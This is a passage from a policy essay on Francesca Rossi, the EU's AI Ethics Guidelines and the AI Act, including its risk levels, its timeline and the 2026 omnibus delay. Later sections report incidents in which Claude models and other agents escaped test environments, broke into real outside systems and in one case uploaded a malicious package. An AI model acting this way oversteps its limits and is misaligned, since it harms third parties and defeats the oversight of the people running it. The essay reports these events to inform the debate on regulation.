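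Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, said in 2019 that she would propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days. In February 2020 she instead published a White Paper, which sets out options before a law. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a University of Vienna philosopher who was also in the group, responded in Tagesspiegel Background with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They welcomed the plan to check high-risk systems before they could be sold in Europe. But they complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without direct input from the group, had not waited for its final results, and had left members to read about it in the press. The White Paper did not mention autonomous weapons, and they asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence that it had. They concluded that the group's few ethicists had been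 "nothing but a fig leaf".

By then they were mainly criticizing the Commission rather than the companies in the group. If officials could ignore the experts so easily, it matters less who won the argument over a heading in the Guidelines. The Commission proposed the AI Act, with its own list of banned uses, in April 2021. The Guidelines did not prevent regulation, though nobody can know whether it would have come sooner without them.

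Metzinger had interests of his own. He represented universities, and he wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics. He and Coeckelbergh also criticised the Commission for ignoring the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. These interests are no reason to dismiss his account of the meetings. He also still supported the broader project, and called the basic European idea exactly right in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics.

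### IBM's endorsement and Rossi's silence

IBM endorsed the Guidelines on the day they were published. In a statement to Verdict, IBM's Martin Jetter said they set "a global standard", that the company was proud to have taken part, and that other countries should follow the group's approach. He did not mention the red lines. IBM might have praised the Guidelines because it agreed with them or because they required little of it, and Jetter's statement is consistent with both explanations.

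Metzinger and Pachl did not accuse Rossi of anything in these articles. Klöver and Fanta name IBM only as one of the employers represented in the group. Klöver and Fanta, Times Higher Education and Meyer do not quote Rossi, and it is unclear whether she ever answered the charge. Jetter's endorsement cannot be taken as her answer. There is also no record of whether she supported the red lines, opposed them or stayed out of the argument.

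The December draft contains one clear trace of Rossi's work. The group took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project that had condensed dozens of earlier principles into a short list. Rossi co-wrote the project's 2018 paper with 12 others, including Floridi and Dignum. In the final Guidelines, the group kept four of the five principles, some under new names, and dropped beneficence, the principle that AI should do good. Smuha lists beneficence among the most disputed points but doesn't say who opposed it.

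## What has Rossi said about the AI Act?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans scoring citizens outright, which the Guidelines did not. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and prohibits those at the highest level, including social scoring.

The next category, high-risk systems, includes AI in some regulated products, such as lifts, and AI used for sensitive purposes in eight areas listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit. The provider, the company that develops the system, must show that the system meets a set of requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee the system. The mortgage system from the earlier example would be high-risk because it judges whether people are creditworthy.

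At the third level, the main duty is to disclose the use of AI. People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally label it. The remaining uses, such as spam filters, bring almost no new duties.

General-purpose models do not fit this scheme because they have no single use, so the Act gives their providers separate duties. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm on the scale of the whole EU market or society, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks found, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

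### How much of the Guidelines became law

Articles 9 to 15 contain the core requirements for high-risk systems, but these seven articles do not match the Guidelines' seven requirements one to one.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main articles | How much became binding for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Most of it: people must be able to monitor the system, overrule it and stop it |
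| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Most of it: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Rules on the quality of data; privacy itself stays under data protection law |
| Transparency | 11, 12, 13 | Most of it: documentation, automatic logs and instructions for deployers |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | Part of it: checks for bias in the data, but no general duty to consult the people affected |
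| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Very little |
| Accountability | 9, 11, 12 | Part of it: records that an auditor can use; other articles deal with complaints and explanations |

Companies can address the rest through voluntary codes of conduct, which the Act encourages. A bank would therefore have to keep logs of its mortgage system's recommendations, but it could decide whether to assess how the system affects a neighbourhood or the skills of the bank's loan officers.

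Lawmakers acknowledged the Guidelines in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without imposing duties. In *Recital 27*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they recall the expert group's work and list its seven requirements, which they call "non-binding ethical principles". The group had used "principles" for something more abstract. In the European Commission's *Recital 7*, lawmakers add that the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Even so, a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the Guidelines.

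### What applies in December 2026

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the annex and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates shortly before the first.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
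| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and much of the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses in the annex, such as credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the two new bans come from the same amending law. The law firm DLA Piper points out that the four levels of risk and the rules on general-purpose models are still in place. But the delay matters for the borrower in the mortgage example because, more than seven years after the Guidelines came out, the articles that turn them into binding rules for a bank's AI are still a year away.

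The Commission's AI Office took on its full enforcement role over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 as scheduled, a date the omnibus did not change, according to ComplexDiscovery. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents built by both companies had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

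### Rossi's position, 2020 to 2023

In July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the Act, Rossi told Il Sole 24 Ore that the first task in regulating AI was to define high risk. Governments might then regulate the uses that could seriously affect people's lives, rather than whole industries. Self-assessment, standards or similar mechanisms could deal with the rest, because regulating low-risk areas "would make no sense". Even for the risky uses, she said only that regulation or co-regulation "may make sense". She worried that laws are rigid while the technology changes quickly.

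Rossi spoke for her employer as well as herself. "At IBM we support this approach," she said, which the company calls precision regulation. She said it was consistent with the Commission's White Paper and with guidelines from the White House.

Rossi describes the Commission's proposal in the undated slides for Japan's communications ministry, so the slides date from after April 2021. Her first point about the proposal is "Regulating AI applications, not AI itself". That was a fair description, because the proposal had four levels of risk and no separate duties for general-purpose models. She put the Guidelines' seven requirements beside the proposal and listed what companies would face, including conformity assessment, auditing and registration of their systems. She also advised companies to anticipate regulation instead of waiting for it. The slides mostly summarize the proposal, so they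 are weaker evidence of her opinion than the interview.

Rossi stated what she wanted more clearly in her written evidence to Italy's Chamber of Deputies, dated 3 October 2023. In *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all'Intelligenza Artificiale*, Rossi (2023) argued that laws should attach risk to the applications of AI rather than to the technology itself, and should give each company duties that suit its role in a long chain of development and use. She counted at least six roles: collecting data, analysing it, using it to train and test a foundation model (her usual term for a general-purpose model), building a more specific model on top, supplying the finished product, and using it. Riskier applications would need closer scrutiny and precise rules for everyone involved.

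This was still essentially precision regulation, although she did not use the phrase. She was firmer than before about the need for law, telling the deputies that laws "are necessary", though not sufficient, because technology moves faster than legislation. Her division of duties along the chain was also more detailed than anything she had said in 2020, when she was mainly concerned with separating high risk from low.

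When the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, IBM (2024) welcomed it in a statement that quoted Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, rather than Rossi. Montgomery said the risk-based approach was in line with IBM's commitment to ethical AI, and offered the company's governance software to customers who had to comply. IBM did not comment on the duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that fits precision regulation least well. The statement is good evidence of IBM's position, but not of what Rossi thought of the final compromise.

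### Can a developer fix bias in a foundation model?

Rossi gave evidence to the Italian parliament while the EU was still debating whether to regulate foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules, arguing that the Act should regulate applications, not technology. Rossi's position was similar, but many people in industry were making the same argument, so the similarity does not show that she influenced the proposal.

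Rossi told the deputies in writing that the risk of bias can be adequately found and reduced only in the more specific models built on a foundation model, because the purpose and context are not known until then.

For mortgages, much of this is right. A foundation model has no approval rates to compare between men and women until a bank uses it to judge applications. The right definition of fairness also depends on the use. A lender would usually want its system to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need a system that takes a patient's sex into account. A developer who removed all differences between the sexes from the foundation model would make it worse for medicine.

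But some faults are visible earlier. For example, a foundation model might understand one dialect much less well than another because its training data contained little of the first. The developer can measure this without knowing whether a bank or a hospital will buy the model. The bank might notice the problem in its own tests, but it can't retrain the model and may not have the data to correct it. If 1,000 companies build on the same model, each would have to find and work around a fault that the model's developer could have reduced once.

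The argument therefore shows that testing the foundation model is not enough and that testing at the point of use is also necessary. It gives no reason to exempt the model's developer, and Rossi did not ask for an exemption, since her chain includes training and testing foundation models. She also wanted companies to be open about what their systems can and can't do, but for competitive advantage and because customers expect it, "not because a law requires it". The Act goes further by requiring developers to inform the companies that build on their models. The Norwegian marketplace that could not answer basic questions about its recommender shows why a buyer might want a legal right to such information.

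The omnibus should make the bank's own tests easier. It extends the legal basis in data protection law for certain kinds of data processing to detect bias, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help the bank detect ethnic discrimination, which is hard to test for without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

### Dangers that appear before any product does

Bias suits Rossi's argument because it depends heavily on context. Some other dangers depend on context much less. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

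Rossi's argument about bias doesn't apply to this case. No bank or hospital was using these models at the time. A model's ability to break into a computer is also much the same whatever product a customer later builds with it, so the developer can test for that ability without knowing what the product is for.

Someone who prefers to regulate applications could answer that a security test is itself a use of AI, and that the models did harm because people had given them tools and, by accident, an internet connection. That is true, and better isolation would have prevented the break-ins. But the rules would then have to cover what a developer does inside its own laboratory, long before anyone sells an application, and a law that attached duties only to uses such as hiring and credit would not cover that work.

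The Act may not cover it either. Its duties for models with systemic risk suit such cases well, since they include testing and reporting serious incidents. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026).

Rossi's 2023 argument was about bias, and it would be unfair to read it as a claim about hacking. In the same evidence, she warned that malicious or ill-informed people could use powerful AI dangerously. Her general rule that risk lies in applications of AI, not in the technology, is harder to defend after the events of 2026.

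### Two objections to regulating by risk

Fanny Hidvegi, who sat on the expert group with Rossi, objects to the Act's risk-based approach itself. Her paper with Leufer, *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, compares the Act with the EU's data protection law, which starts from people's rights. It argues that the move away from rights makes the Act less able to protect people, and notes that industry has celebrated the move.

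The Act treats AI that sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI that sets prices for car insurance. A driver who pays too much because of a biased model has still suffered discrimination, but the insurer has none of the duties in Articles 9 to 15. Rossi reminded the deputies that many sectors already have laws against discrimination, and said that lawmakers should work out how to adapt them to AI. The driver could rely on those laws, but it would be harder to prove that the model was biased without the logs and documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

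Other critics support risk-based regulation but doubt that the Act is an example of it. Lawmakers drew up a fixed list of high-risk uses with little evidence of how often each one does harm, and negotiators added to it without much explanation. Lawmakers also did not weigh a system's benefits separately against its dangers. A simple program that follows fixed rules can face the same duties as an unpredictable one that learns from data. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is similarly flawed, because the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model will do in a particular setting.

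This criticism is closer to Rossi's own concerns. In 2020 she wanted to regulate particular uses and keep the rules adaptable. The Act lets a provider show that a system on the list poses no significant risk, and it allows the Commission to amend the list. But a provider that has to prove its tool is harmless may not find the regulation very precise. One advantage of a fixed list is that a bank can look up whether the rules apply to it.

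### What Rossi said in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities. *Il potere di decidere chi rallenta* (Cerra, 2026) reports that others in the industry joined him within hours. US President Donald Trump replied that slowing down would help China. By the time Rossi gave her interviews that autumn, the debate had moved from how to classify mortgage software to whether anyone could control the pace of AI.

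The Italian magazine Formiche asked Rossi in October whether competition between the US and China would prevent shared rules. In Covato (2026), *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*, she answered that agreement was difficult but possible, because no country wants AI that escapes control or carries out large-scale cyberattacks. She saw the most room for agreement in technical work, such as standards, testing methods and sharing safety practices. She said technical standards have often overcome political divisions because they meet shared practical needs.

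Standards matter for the Act too, because a provider can show that it complies by following an approved European standard. But agreeing on standards takes time. Delays in writing the European ones were among the Commission's reasons for wanting to postpone the high-risk duties, even though EU countries already had a shared law to work from. The US and China have no such law, and they might agree on how to measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack but still disagree about what to do if it can.

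Her answer also adds to her 2023 position, because testing whether a system might escape control means examining the model and its safeguards, whatever product it ends up in. Rossi presented this as a matter for standards and cooperation, and did not call for a law on models. She still holds her older concerns. Asked which present risks people underestimate, she began with discrimination in work, credit and health care, and suggested that the most neglected might be the loss of human judgement from relying too much on machines.

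Rossi also told Covato that safety does not have to be balanced against competitiveness. She expects the real advantage in the coming years to come from trustworthy systems rather than the most powerful models. This extends her 2019 argument from trust to competition between countries as well as companies. EU governments seem less sure. When they approved the omnibus, which put off safety duties by more than a year, they called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement. They could reply that unclear duties cost money without making anyone safer, and they promised greater legal certainty in the same statement. Rossi had told the Italian deputies in 2023 that legal uncertainty can hold small companies back, but that a lack of trust, money and skills does so even more. If she was right, a later deadline will help these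 companies adopt AI only a little.

She was blunter at an event held by the news agency Adnkronos on 26 November. "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible," she said, as Pulcini (2026) reported in *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile*. Her reason was that some people would agree to slow down and others would not. The longer extract in Zazoom's *Rossi Ibm* (2026) includes a second reason, that a plan to slow new capabilities treats their development as separate from that of governance. She would rather build governance into the process from the start.

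Her first reason is serious, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. But "impossible" is too strong. Il Post's *Cosa vuol dire rallentare le AI* (2026) says, more carefully, that slowing down is difficult while no law requires it. Governments could require it, at least in their own markets, and Rossi herself had said in October that rival countries share an interest in keeping AI under control.

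Her second reason may separate her from Amodei less than it seems to. Governance built into development has to include the power to say no. IBM's ethics board has that power, and using it can slow a project. If an AI developer had a similar board and a new model broke out of its test environment, the board would have to hold the model back until someone fixed the problem.
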